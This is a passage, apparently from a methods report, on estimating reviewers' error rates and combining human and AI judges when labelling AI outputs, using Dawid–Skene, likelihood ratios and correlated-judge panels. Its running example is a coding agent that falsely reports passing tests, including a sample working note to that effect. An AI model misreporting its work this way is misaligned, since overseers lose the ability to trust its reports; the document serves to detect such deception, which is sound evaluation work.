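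Its weakness is that it can give equally good experts very different weights. A perfectly calibrated expert's score is roughly equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. So if two such experts give equally narrow ranges, one will get at least three times the other's weight about a third of the time, by luck. Adding test questions makes it easier to detect badly calibrated experts, but it doesn't make the scores of perfectly calibrated experts less variable, because each score is the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one observed.

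The weights will also look better than they are if the organiser tests them on the same questions used to set them, just as a regression usually fits its own sample better than new data. Skill at the test questions may not carry over to the real ones, which nobody can answer yet. A cautious organiser could use the scores to exclude people who are clearly unreliable and weight the rest equally.

Burgman and colleagues, who based their question format on Cooke's work, found that the plain group average was about as accurate as the most highly regarded member, or more accurate, in nearly every workshop. The comparison gave the average an advantage, because the group had discussed the questions, while the individual's estimates seem to date from before the discussion. A team doesn't need Cooke's formula for a flag-or-pass label, because it can calculate the reviewer's likelihood ratio directly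 from her measured error rates.

### Screening people who rate AI outputs

Most of the recent studies of expert ratings chose raters for their qualifications, as with the three psychiatrists and the practising lawyers. Russell and colleagues instead screened recruits with five difficult articles.

Testing people on five articles takes little effort and works as a first filter, but the test is too short to be the final one. Someone who flips a coin for each article has a 19% chance of passing by getting at least four right, so the longer test that Russell and colleagues gave next was essential.

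A company that screens 1,000 applicants has a bigger problem:

| Test | Guessers who pass, per 1,000 | Chance that a rater who is right 90% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 right out of 5 | about 190 | 92% |
| At least 18 right out of 20 | fewer than 1 | 68% |

The longer test rejects nearly all the guessers but also a third of the good raters. A company with plenty of applicants may accept that, but one that needs rare specialists could use the short test first and give a longer one to those who pass.

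Neither an entrance test nor a check of diplomas can show who will do the work later. An applicant can have a friend or a language model answer the test questions, and a genuine expert can hand her account to someone else once she has the job. Hidden test items in the daily work would reveal the drop in accuracy in either case, unless the substitute is just as good, and then the labels are no worse.

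The choice of answer key also matters. A company can easily screen applicants by how often they agree with its own staff. If the staff prefer long answers, that test will select people who also prefer long answers, and their later agreement with the staff will look like confirmation. These recruits are much like Goldman's followers, though they may never have met the staff.

### When the answer key is wrong

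Even a carefully built answer key can contain mistakes. The fingerprint researchers meant to use 150 matching and 150 non-matching pairs. According to To and Cuellar, a misnamed file put one crime-scene print into two non-matching pairs, which left 149 matching and 151 non-matching pairs. The researchers found the error and counted the pairs correctly.

A single uncorrected labelling error could have tripled the study's false positive rate, from 0.2% to 0.6%. If one of the 151 "non-matching" pairs had really come from the same finger, about 75 examiners would have seen it. At the study's average rate, about 47 of them would have correctly identified it, and the study would have counted their answers as false positives, in addition to the real 23.

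The general formula is:

measured false positive rate = (1 − *e*) × true false positive rate + *e* × sensitivity

Here *e* is the share of the key's non-cases that are really cases. If a reviewer has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, and *e* is 5%, her measured false positive rate is 5.9%. Her flags then seem to have a likelihood ratio of about 14, when the true ratio is 40. Errors of this kind inflate the measured rate most for good reviewers, because they flag more of the cases the key missed.

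The formula assumes that the key's errors are independent of the reviewer's. If the people who wrote the key tend to make the same mistakes as she does, she will look more accurate than she is. For example, if they miss the same subtle deceptions, the key will count her misses as correct passes.

A record of who or what wrote each article is a more reliable answer key than automated tests for code or the quality level that a model was told to aim for, because the record can be wrong only through a clerical error.

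A team can look for mistakes in its answer key by rechecking the items on which several good reviewers disagree with the key. But if it rechecks only those items, every correction will raise the reviewers' scores, even when the correction is wrong. The team should also recheck a random sample of the items on which the reviewers and the key agree, and the people rechecking shouldn't know which group an item came from.

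## How can error rates be estimated when there is no answer key?

For many AI transcripts, a team has no answer key and has to estimate how often its raters are wrong from their verdicts alone.

### What agreement implies

Suppose two raters give yes/no labels, each is right with probability *p* on any item, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

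Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (1 ± √(2 × agreement − 1)) ÷ 2

If the raters agree on 70% of items, *p* is either about 82% or about 18%, because two raters who are usually wrong can agree as often as two who are usually right. If they can do the task at all, 82% is the sensible reading. The formula works well for the lawyers who chose between legal documents, because their mistakes seem to have been mostly unrelated.

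The formula fails when raters share a bias. Two raters who both flag every false statement, including honest mistakes, will agree on every transcript, and the formula will give them an error rate of zero.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) provides a real example. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers checked chatbots' answers to medical questions, section by section, for factual errors. Pairs of these first-pass annotators agreed on 85% of sections, so the formula gives an accuracy of about 92%. GPT-5 then looked for errors too, and medical experts reviewed 834 sections. In nearly all of these, the annotators had disagreed with each other or an annotator had disagreed with GPT-5. The experts found errors in 84% of the sections they reviewed, and the annotators had flagged only about one in six of those errors. If the experts were right, the annotators' accuracy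 over all the sections that made factual claims was about 72%, even assuming the annotators made no mistakes outside the 834.

The annotators mostly failed in the same way, by missing errors. An error could be a single phrase in a long, otherwise correct answer, and two annotators who both miss it count as agreeing.

Even a correct accuracy figure wouldn't give the two error rates needed for a likelihood ratio. If 5% of transcripts are deceptive, two raters who pass every transcript always agree and are 95% accurate, but their sensitivity is zero.

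### The Dawid–Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate separate error rates for each rater. They were interested in patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. For yes/no labels, the method works like this:

1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
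2. Treat the guesses as an answer key, and calculate the base rate and each rater's sensitivity and false positive rate.
3. Use those figures to re-estimate the labels. For each item, start with the odds given by the base rate and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of each rater's verdict.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

After the first round, the labels are probabilities. A transcript that is 70% likely to be deceptive counts as 0.7 of a deceptive transcript and 0.3 of an honest one in the next calculation of the error rates.

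Suppose raters A, B and C label 100 transcripts:

| Verdicts | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 44 |
| C disagrees with A and B | 30 |
| B disagrees with A and C | 14 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 12 |

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that the majority flags exactly half of the transcripts in each row. Each rater's accuracy is then the same on deceptive and honest transcripts, so one figure per rater is enough.

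A disagrees with the majority on 12 transcripts, so A's first estimated accuracy is 88%. B's is 86% and C's is 70%. Now take a transcript that A flags and the others pass. The prior odds are even, so the new odds of deception are:

(0.88 ÷ 0.12) × (0.14 ÷ 0.86) × (0.30 ÷ 0.70) = 0.51

That is a probability of about 34%. The majority verdict of "honest" is still more likely to be right, but it no longer counts as certain, and this changes the next estimates of accuracy:

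| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 88% | 86% | 70% |
| Second estimate | 86% | 84% | 63% |
| Final estimate | 90% | 80% | 60% |

With the final figures, the odds for the same transcript are 9 × 0.25 × 0.67, or 1.5. A's verdict is now 60% likely to be right, although two people disagree with it. The algorithm takes dozens of rounds to reach these figures, and Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure".

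It may seem odd that the raters' verdicts can reveal who is best. In this simple case, the agreement between each pair of raters is enough. If two raters have accuracies *a* and *b* and make independent mistakes, then:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a* − 1) × (2*b* − 1)

A and B agree on 74 transcripts, A and C on 58, and B and C on 56. Those three numbers give three equations, and the only solution in which the raters beat chance has A right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 60%. C must be the least accurate because C agrees least with the other two, and A must be more accurate than B because A agrees with C more often than B does.

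### Using it on ratings of AI outputs

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the comparisons that developers use to train language models. Ordinary training methods treat a three-to-two vote for one reply the same as a five-to-nothing vote. Huang's team instead estimates how often each annotator reports each of three verdicts (one reply is better, the other is better, or they tie) for each possible true preference. The team then drops the comparisons it classifies as ties and gives the rest more weight in training when reliable annotators agree. A comparison on which reliable annotators split evenly still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

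Huang and colleagues' model gives each annotator one set of error rates, whatever the item, so an annotator who happens to get many ambiguous comparisons will tend to look less reliable. Their claim that the method won't unfairly penalise such an annotator therefore seems too generous. They report that models trained this way perform better, so the weights are useful, but this doesn't show that each annotator's estimated error rates are correct.

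### How the estimates go wrong

The method assumes that every item has one true label, that each rater's error rates are the same for all items with that label, and that raters' mistakes on those items are independent of each other. Starting from a majority vote also assumes that most raters are better than chance.

Suppose A and B wrongly believe that any false statement is deceptive, while C knows that honest mistakes don't count. Out of 100 transcripts, A and B flag the same 50, of which 20 are honest mistakes. C flags only the 30 that are deceptive. Under the method, A and B appear to make no errors, and C appears to miss 20 of 50 deceptive transcripts. In fact C makes no errors, and A and B have a false positive rate of 20 ÷ 70, or 29%. Running the procedure for longer doesn't help, because A and B's consensus fits the verdicts perfectly. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which used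 the method on language models that classify administrative texts, says that an unsupervised model "recovers at best the readers' consensus".

Raters' mistakes can also be correlated without a shared rule, because some items are harder than others. If everybody does worse on subtle lies, when one rater misses a lie, the others are more likely to miss it too. Dawid and Skene's model has no term for difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends considering an alternative called GLAD, which gives each item a difficulty and each rater an ability. However, GLAD assumes a rater's errors are symmetric, so it is less suitable for a rater who misses many deceptive transcripts but rarely labels an honest one deceptive.

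The best measurements of correlated errors come from panels of AI judges. One way to express the problem is to ask how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. The formula gives that result when *r* is about 0.44, and at that correlation adding more judges could never make the panel equivalent to more than 2.3. Established methods of combining the verdicts, including some trained on the right answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

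Language models may be an extreme case of judges with shared influences. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that they share training data and often belong to the same model family. Human raters who learned from the same manual and trainer have shared influences too. Some newer methods, such as the one in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), estimate the dependence between judges instead of assuming there is none, but they can't detect a mistake that every judge makes.

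Two raters giving yes/no labels are too few to determine the error rates. There are five unknowns: the base rate, two sensitivities and two false positive rates. The raters' verdicts fall into four patterns whose shares must add up to 100%, so they supply only three independent numbers, and many sets of error rates fit equally well. Three raters supply seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate the error rates but not to test the assumptions. Four raters supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, so a poor fit can reveal some kinds of correlated error.

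A team with only two raters therefore needs information from another source. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method on two AI classifiers, but set the starting values with 400 human labels and assumed that each classifier is mostly right. Error rates estimated this way depend heavily on the labels and the assumption.

### Showing a reviewer the same item twice

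A team with a single reviewer can hide some old items in her new work and see whether she labels them the same way. At least one of two conflicting verdicts is wrong, so her inconsistency limits how accurate she can be. If she doesn't remember the items, the formula for two raters gives that limit. For example, a reviewer who repeats 70% of her yes/no verdicts can't be right more than 82% of the time. Repeating her verdicts doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since she could make the same mistake both times. If she does remember her earlier verdicts, she will look more consistent than she is, so it helps to wait before retesting her. Researchers who retested fingerprint examiners waited about seven months.

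In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) expected people to disagree about what is hateful, so they asked each annotator a set of smaller questions that let them look for contradictions within that person's answers. This catches carelessness without penalizing unusual views, but it misses errors that come from consistently applying a mistaken view of hate speech.

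A reviewer could also be perfectly consistent by giving everything the same score. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), the psychologists Weiss and Shanteau therefore combined two requirements: an expert should treat different cases differently and similar cases alike. Their *Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index* (CWS) is a ratio:

CWS = variation between different items ÷ variation between repeats of the same item

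Suppose reviewers D and E each score four transcripts twice for deceptiveness, from 0 to 10. The two kinds of variation are mean squares, the averages used in analysis of variance:

| | D's two scores | E's two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 5 |
| Transcript 2 | 3, 4 | 6, 2 |
| Transcript 3 | 6, 7 | 4, 8 |
| Transcript 4 | 8, 9 | 9, 5 |
| Variation between transcripts | 19.3 | 6.7 |
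| Variation between repeats | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| CWS | 39 | 0.8 |

Random scoring gives a CWS of around 1, so E's scores show no sign of skill. D's might, but a reviewer who scored every transcript by its length would have an infinite CWS, because her scores would differ between transcripts and never change on a repeat. A low CWS is therefore good evidence against a claim to expertise, but a high one shows only that the reviewer responds consistently to some feature of the transcripts.

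Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, used the CWS index on people who rated the risk in flying scenarios. Flight experience had no relationship with CWS scores, and qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students didn't differ significantly. This could mean that experience hadn't taught the pilots to judge weather risk, or that geography students can be just as consistent about the wrong features, and CWS scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

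### The mix of cases

D's index would fall if the four transcripts were all moderately suspicious, even if D judged as carefully as before. Agreement between raters also depends on the mix of items, as it did for the diabetes specialists. A study of physics exams shows how large this effect can be.

Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, had four instructors score ten handwritten answers to one projectile-motion problem, using a rubric that gave up to three points for each of six skills. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.92 for the seven very strong or very weak scripts and 0.28 for the three in the middle. Tang and colleagues describe these as ICCs for the average of the raters, but they match the published scores only when calculated as single-rater ICCs. The ICCs for the average of the four instructors would be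 about 0.98 and 0.61.

The instructors disagreed only a little more about the average scripts than about the very strong and very weak ones, which is not enough to conclude that they could hardly mark an average script. The standard deviation of the four scores for a script was typically about 2.1 points in the middle group and 1.5 in the other. The groups differed far more in the spread of their average scores, which ran from 4.75 to 18 among the very strong and very weak scripts but only from 11.5 to 14.25 in the middle group.

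We can separate the two effects using the published scores. The error variance on the middle scripts was about 4.3, and the variance between the very strong and very weak scripts was about 35. If the instructors had marked that varied group as inconsistently as they marked the middle one, the ICC would have been 35 ÷ (35 + 4.3), or about 0.89. So greater inconsistency accounts for a drop from 0.92 to 0.89, and the similarity of the middle scripts accounts for the rest of the drop to 0.28. The 0.28 is also very imprecise because it is based on only three scripts.

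The low figure still matters to a student near a grade boundary, whose result may depend on who marks the script. A team that reviews AI outputs should likewise measure agreement on the items its raters will have to tell apart.

In a second round, the same instructors used a more detailed checklist and reached an ICC of 0.89 on middle scripts. The checklist may have helped, but this round used different scripts, so the mix of scripts could again explain some of the improvement.

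### Finding out the truth another way

Every method so far uses only the raters' verdicts, so none can detect a mistake that all the raters share. A team needs information from outside the panel to detect such a mistake.

Researchers can create items whose correct labels they already know, for example by telling a model to insert a factual error. In Cecil and Freedman's study, the reviewed sections included 35 where the prompt should have produced an error that neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had reported. Measuring agreement could not have revealed these misses. But a model doesn't always do what its prompt asks, so some of the 35 may have contained no error.

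For *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) generated 100 chatbot conversations with known labels for qualities such as factual accuracy and helpfulness. A second round of annotation on 50 of them agreed with those labels at a kappa of 0.69. That agreement is decent but imperfect, so a rater who disagrees with a built-in label isn't always wrong. Generated items may also be easier or stranger than natural ones.

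When a team builds items for deception, it can be surer that a claim is false than of why the agent made it. If the team disables the test runner, any claim to have passed the tests must be false. Telling the agent to lie gives the team a better idea of why it made the claim, but an agent that lies on instruction may write differently from one that lies unprompted.

Sometimes a team can estimate error rates by waiting for the outcome, such as whether code that a reviewer approved fails in use. But her verdict often determines which outcomes anyone sees. Suppose she blocks 100 changes and passes 900, of which 18 later cause a failure. If all the blocked changes were faulty, she caught 100 of 118 faults, or 85%. If none were, she caught none of the 18. The team can narrow that range only by testing some of the blocked changes, perhaps in a copy of the system where a failure does no harm. Outcomes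 can also have other causes, and a lie that nobody acts on may never have a visible outcome.

The remaining option is to investigate some items more fully than a rater could. For the coding agent, that might mean rerunning it under changed conditions. For medical answers, Cecil and Freedman used both experts, who relied on their training, and professional fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence. The experts and fact-checkers disagreed on 27% of the sections. Only the experts saw an error in 18%, and only the fact-checkers did in 9%. Two experts who reviewed the same section agreed 81% of the time, but mainly because they flagged almost everything. Their agreement was barely above chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.05).

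The adjudicators worked almost entirely on sections already under suspicion, which may have made them quicker to find fault. The investigation also couldn't find errors in sections that nobody had questioned. But both kinds of adjudicator found many errors that annotators had missed, and a readiness to find fault probably doesn't account for all of them. The experts' verdicts are good evidence that the first-pass labels undercount errors, but they aren't reliable enough to serve as an answer key for any individual section.

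### When there may be no error to estimate

In the example of the two raters who flagged honest mistakes, the definition of deception showed that C was right. Now suppose the three raters are judging whether a chatbot's reply to a bereaved user is appropriate. A and B object to any joke, and C accepts gentle ones. If their verdicts follow the same pattern as before, the Dawid–Skene method will again estimate that A and B are perfect and that C misses 20 of 50 bad replies. But there may be no fact about jokes and grief that C has missed, in which case the 40% "miss rate" only measures how much C's standard differs from the majority's.

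The psychiatrist who wanted every reply to include an explicit AI disclaimer would also be counted as making errors on a panel of colleagues who didn't. Jafari and colleagues found that expert's scores internally consistent, at least on the quality factors, so repeating items probably wouldn't have removed the "errors". Huang's team says that its "true preference" is a statistical summary and isn't meant to force a single objectively correct answer. But its training procedure gives less weight to annotators who depart from that summary, whether they are careless or have a minority taste.

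Whether this is a problem depends on why the developer asked people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's own judgement, in which case departures from it are errors. They can provide evidence about some further fact, in which case it makes sense to estimate how often they are wrong, if their mistakes are independent enough. Or they can have authority of their own, as members of the public with a say in how the system behaves. Someone outvoted in that third role hasn't made a mistake, so there is no error rate to estimate.

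## How much weight should each judgement get, and how can they be combined?

People who rely on a fallible verdict seldom know exactly how often such verdicts are wrong. Testing a reviewer on 40 transcripts leaves her error rates uncertain, and the only evidence of an untested reviewer's accuracy is her CV. A reviewer's flag still has a likelihood ratio, even when its exact value is unknown.

### One flag from a reviewer whose error rates are uncertain

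The chance that she flags a deceptive transcript is the average of all the sensitivities she might have, with the more probable ones counting for more. The same goes for honest transcripts and her false positive rate. So:

likelihood ratio of one flag = expected sensitivity ÷ expected false positive rate

Someone who knows nothing about the reviewer can treat every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a *uniform prior*. Both expected rates are then 50%, and the ratio is 1. After she flags *k* of *n* test items, the expected rate is (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), as if she had judged two more items and flagged one of them.

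| What we know about the reviewer | Expected sensitivity | Expected false positive rate | Ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Only that she does better than chance | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Caught 18 of 20 true cases, no false alarms in 20 non-cases | 19/22 | 1/22 | 19 |
| Caught 36 of 40, no false alarms in 40 | 37/42 | 1/42 | 37 |

The raw rates in the third row, 90% and 0%, would give an infinite ratio, but 20 honest transcripts are too few to justify that. Doubling the size of the test nearly doubles the ratio, even though her percentages stay the same.

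*The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (Lund and Iyer, 2024) works through a similar calculation for a juror, Alice, who hears a fingerprint examiner, Bert, declare an identification. Alice assumes only that Bert has some skill, and she gives his conclusion a likelihood ratio of 4. (It is 4 rather than 2 because he has three possible answers, "identification", "inconclusive" and "exclusion".) Bert then shows her test results in which examiners identified 3,663 of 5,969 matching pairs and wrongly declared an identification for 6 of 4,083 non-matching pairs. Her ratio rises to 358. Dividing the raw rates would give about 418.

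These results come from the large fingerprint study of 2011, so the 358 is right for Bert only if he is typical.

Lund and Iyer also show that a verdict can be stronger evidence than its wording suggests. In a 2014 study of cartridge cases, examiners answered "inconclusive" for 1% of pairs fired by the same gun and 33.7% of pairs fired by different guns. That answer therefore reduced the odds of a match to about a thirty-third of what they had been, whereas the same answer from the fingerprint examiners tested in 2025 barely changed the odds.

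A team can learn something about an untested reviewer by counting her flags. If she flags half of all transcripts and only 5% are deceptive, she must be flagging at least 45 of every 95 honest ones. Her false positive rate is then at least 47%, and the likelihood ratio of her flag can't be above about 2.1.

### What experience adds

Lund and Iyer say that an expert's confidence, prestige and years of study don't indicate how much weight her opinion deserves. This is slightly too strong for years of study, because a team may have tested other people with the same background and can use their results in place of the uniform prior.

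Suppose comparable reviewers averaged 75% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate, and differed from one another just enough for the group's record to count as much as 20 test items of each kind. (The less the members differ, the more items the record counts for.) An untested member starts with a ratio of 7.5. If she then catches 18 of 20 and raises no false alarms in 20, her expected rates are 33/40 and 2/40, and her ratio is 16.5. This is a little below the 19 from the uniform prior, because the group's record makes a false positive rate close to zero less plausible.

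Experience should affect a reviewer's weight only if it separates groups that perform differently. Passport officers with long service were no more accurate than newer ones, so length of service shouldn't change the starting ratio. Experience editing AI text does seem to help, but only modestly. Of the ten people Russell and colleagues recruited for that kind of background, four proved to be experts. If those four have the experts' first measured rates and the other six perform like the weak annotators, an untested applicant from that pool has an expected sensitivity of about 71% and a false positive rate of about 33%, so a flag has a ratio of roughly 2. (This may underestimate the six, most of whom failed only the short, difficult first test.) That background therefore moves the ratio from 1 to about 2, and a short test can move it much further.

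When a reviewer has taken a test, their result can also be adjusted towards the group's average. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) did this for the 169 examiners in the 2011 fingerprint study. Even the highest estimated rate of false identification was well below that examiner's raw error rate. Another examiner had made two false identifications, but the analysis suggests that this may have been bad luck, since their other decisions looked careful. The paper also acknowledges that the method may be too coarse to judge individuals. This is a problem if most reviewers are good and a few are terrible, as one of the fingerprint examiners tested in 2025 apparently was, because pulling every estimate towards the average makes the worst reviewers look better than they are.

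### Adding the two verdicts

Two people's likelihood ratios can be multiplied if their errors are independent, meaning that one person's verdict doesn't help to predict the other's among deceptive transcripts or among honest ones. Taking base-2 logarithms turns the ratios into scores that can be added, where +1 doubles the odds and −1 halves them.

In the invented case from the start of the discussion, the ten-year reviewer called the coding agent deceptive and the protocol rater did not. The reviewer's sensitivity was 90% and false positive rate 30%, while the rater's were 50% and 2%. The reviewer's flag scores +1.58 and the rater's non-flag −0.97, which add up to +0.61, a ratio of 1.5. The table gives all four possible results, starting from a 5% chance of deception.

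| Reviewer | Rater | Sum of scores | Joint ratio | Chance of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | +6.2 | 75 | 80% |
| Passes | Flags | +1.8 | 3.6 | 16% |
| Flags | Passes | +0.6 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| Passes | Passes | −3.8 | 0.07 | 0.4% |

If the rater had been able to answer "unclear", the earlier ratio of 1.7 would apply, making the joint ratio 5 and the chance of deception about 21%. Either result is enough to justify rerunning the agent, but is weak grounds for accusing it of deception.

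### Errors that two people share

The 75 in the top row is the figure most likely to be wrong. It rests on the assumption that the reviewer is no more likely to flag an honest transcript if the rater flags it too. Suppose instead that the same supervisor trained both, and that the rater flags only transcripts that the reviewer also flags. Both then flag 50% of deceptive transcripts and 2% of honest ones, which gives a ratio of 25. The rater's flag alone gives the same ratio, so the reviewer's agreement adds nothing. When only the reviewer flags a transcript, the ratio barely changes, from 1.5 to 1.4.

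Treating correlated flags as independent overstates the evidence more as the panel grows. Five independent flags with a ratio of 3 each would have a joint ratio of 243. If the panel's errors correlate as strongly as those of the nine AI judges, the five flags are worth only about 1.8 independent ones, and the joint ratio falls to roughly 7. The problem gets worse when AI models check other AI models' evaluations. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that such a chain can amplify a shared preference for fluency over accuracy while the models keep agreeing with one another.

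Even reviewers who have nothing else in common read the same transcript. If 2% of honest transcripts would look deceptive to any careful reader, perhaps because the software cut the log short, then even a unanimous panel of a thousand can't have a likelihood ratio above 50. Rerunning the agent can provide stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the same log.

### Ratings first, impression second

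One person can also supply both kinds of judgement. The best-known procedure for this came from the Israeli army, where Kahneman had found that interviewers' overall ratings predicted recruits' performance poorly. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony describe the procedure he introduced in 1956 in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. Interviewers scored six attributes separately: sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought and what was then called "masculine pride". The simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than an intuitive evaluation made after an unstructured interview. Interviewers' intuitive predictions were also useful when made after they had scored the six attributes, and combining these predictions with the average worked best.

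The three conclude that intuition becomes much more accurate if people delay it until the end of a structured process. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the delay. Interviewers who had to score punctuality presumably asked about it, so their final intuition may have improved because they had learned more about the recruit.

The *mediating assessments protocol* extends the idea to business decisions. Kahneman told the Washington Post, in an interview carried by the NZ Herald, that its purpose is "basically to delay intuition". A board considering an acquisition first lists the questions that matter, such as hidden liabilities or the quality of the management. It rates each using only the evidence for that question. Members hold back general remarks until all the ratings are on display, then discuss the deal as a whole and vote. One venture capital firm that adopted the approach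 rates founders by comparing them with named founders it already knows, which brings comparative judgement into each rating. Its members say the protocol saves time and has led to several better decisions, but Kahneman and his co-authors admit that measurable effects will take years to appear.

They advise against giving the assessments explicit weights, mainly because executives reject formulas, a reason unrelated to accuracy. The hiring studies found that people lose accuracy when they combine assessments without a formula. For labels on AI outputs, a team could have the reviewer answer each written condition and then record her overall impression. The team could then combine the two using a fixed rule, with weights estimated from test items. It shouldn't simply add the two scores, because one person's answers about the same transcript are bound to share errors.

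Asking separate questions doesn't guarantee independent answers either. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people rating AI answers on a list of criteria merged the criteria into a few broad impressions. They tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. The three psychiatrists' harm scores had the same problem. Giving different conditions to different raters would help, but it has drawbacks.

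### When to overrule the rule

Meehl, a leading advocate of formulas, also gave the standard exception to them. A formula may predict with high confidence that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

A fact has to be unusual to justify overruling the protocol rater. After the rater passes a transcript, the chance of deception is 2.6%. To make deception more likely than not, the reviewer needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37, meaning it is about 37 times as likely to appear in a deceptive case as in an honest one. Her general impression has a ratio of 3, so if she overruled the rater on impression alone, she would be wrong more than nine times in ten. But suppose she finds the note "say the tests passed so the user stops asking" in the agent's working files. If such notes turn up in 20% of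 deceptive cases and 0.1% of honest ones, the ratio is 200, and she should overrule the rater.

Other people can also check a broken leg. The mediating assessments protocol allows for facts of this kind. For example, proof of accounting fraud ends the discussion at once, regardless of the other ratings. A labelling team can likewise list in advance what justifies an override and ask for the evidence each time.

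It is harder to say how often overrides help in practice. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, people's departures from their own usual weights had almost no correlation with the right answer. This is evidence against frequent exceptions, but weaker evidence against rare ones, because a judge who makes one excellent exception in 200 cases and otherwise adds noise would also show a correlation near zero. A team can estimate how often its own overrides help by keeping both the rule's label and the reviewer's, and investigating a random sample of the cases where they differ.

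### From an expert's judgement to a list

A team can also try to write the protocol from experts' judgements, instead of combining the two. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, did this with people whose expertise came from their own lives: 10 blind or partially sighted people in the UK, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Participants looked at pictures of objects they knew well, such as a guide cane or a racing boat, or heard the pictures described. They said whether each picture could represent the object to the public, and why, and then named the features that mattered most. The researchers separated visible features from the reasons behind them and wrote yes/no criteria, all of which an image had to meet.

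The criteria left out features that participants disagreed about, such as red reflective tape on a cane. This makes the criteria easier to defend, but the final labels no longer show that participants disagreed about a third of the images.

When a researcher applied the criteria by hand, the labels matched the participants' majority view on more than 80% of the images. These were the same images and opinions that had produced the criteria, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, so agreement might be lower on new images.

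More was lost when GPT-4o, a 2024 model, applied the criteria to new images. For Pallanguzhi, a traditional board game, it agreed with the human labels 78% of the time. Only 18% of the images were appropriate, so rejecting every image would have scored 82%. The model recognised just 22% of the appropriate ones. It agreed with the human labels 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether dots formed a valid braille cell. A blind reader knows what a braille cell is like, but someone can read a criterion that names it and still be unable to recognise one. The guidebook that Russell and colleagues compiled from their experts' clues may have had the same problem.

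Other teams use language models to write the criteria too. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), a model sorts experts' open comments under the headings of an existing rubric. It keeps or strengthens each criterion and adds a new one only where the comments expose a gap. This saves effort, but it starts from the developer's idea of quality and has no heading for an expert's objection that the whole list measures the wrong things.

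### A standard that moves

All of this depends on the expert having a settled standard to write down. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. The participants had up to 40 minutes to grade outputs as good or bad and choose criteria, using a tool that generated checks and kept those that best matched their grades.

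The participants' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two people began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that *most* of the items be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

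People could also accept the same wording but mean different things by it. All nine wanted no hashtags in the output. One took this to mean that the model shouldn't extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same check for the symbol, which suited only the second.

Reviewers' criteria can drift, which complicates every error rate. If a reviewer failed an output in the morning and would pass it in the afternoon, a repeat test counts that as an inconsistency. But she may have learned something in between, or she may have lowered her standard to fit what the model produces. Shankar and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, though the study's forty minutes were too short to tell.

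Later work leaves open whether criteria settle. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that specialists added criteria about formatting and readability once they had seen outputs, but it was unclear whether this was real drift or a reaction to those particular outputs. In the project described in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts made their criteria more descriptive during an early review, but made no major changes after using the chatbot themselves. So criteria may settle, at least for one product. The developers then relied on what they had picked up in meetings to judge how the experts would apply the criteria. A short blind comparison would have tested their judgement. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) adds that rules get more complex as the material gets more varied, because they have to cover more edge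 cases.

To separate learning from accommodation, researchers could show two groups of experts the outputs of two different models, let each group revise its criteria, and then swap the outputs. The two groups' criteria should converge if the experts are learning what they value, but will follow whichever model's outputs each group is seeing if the experts are adjusting to what they are shown.

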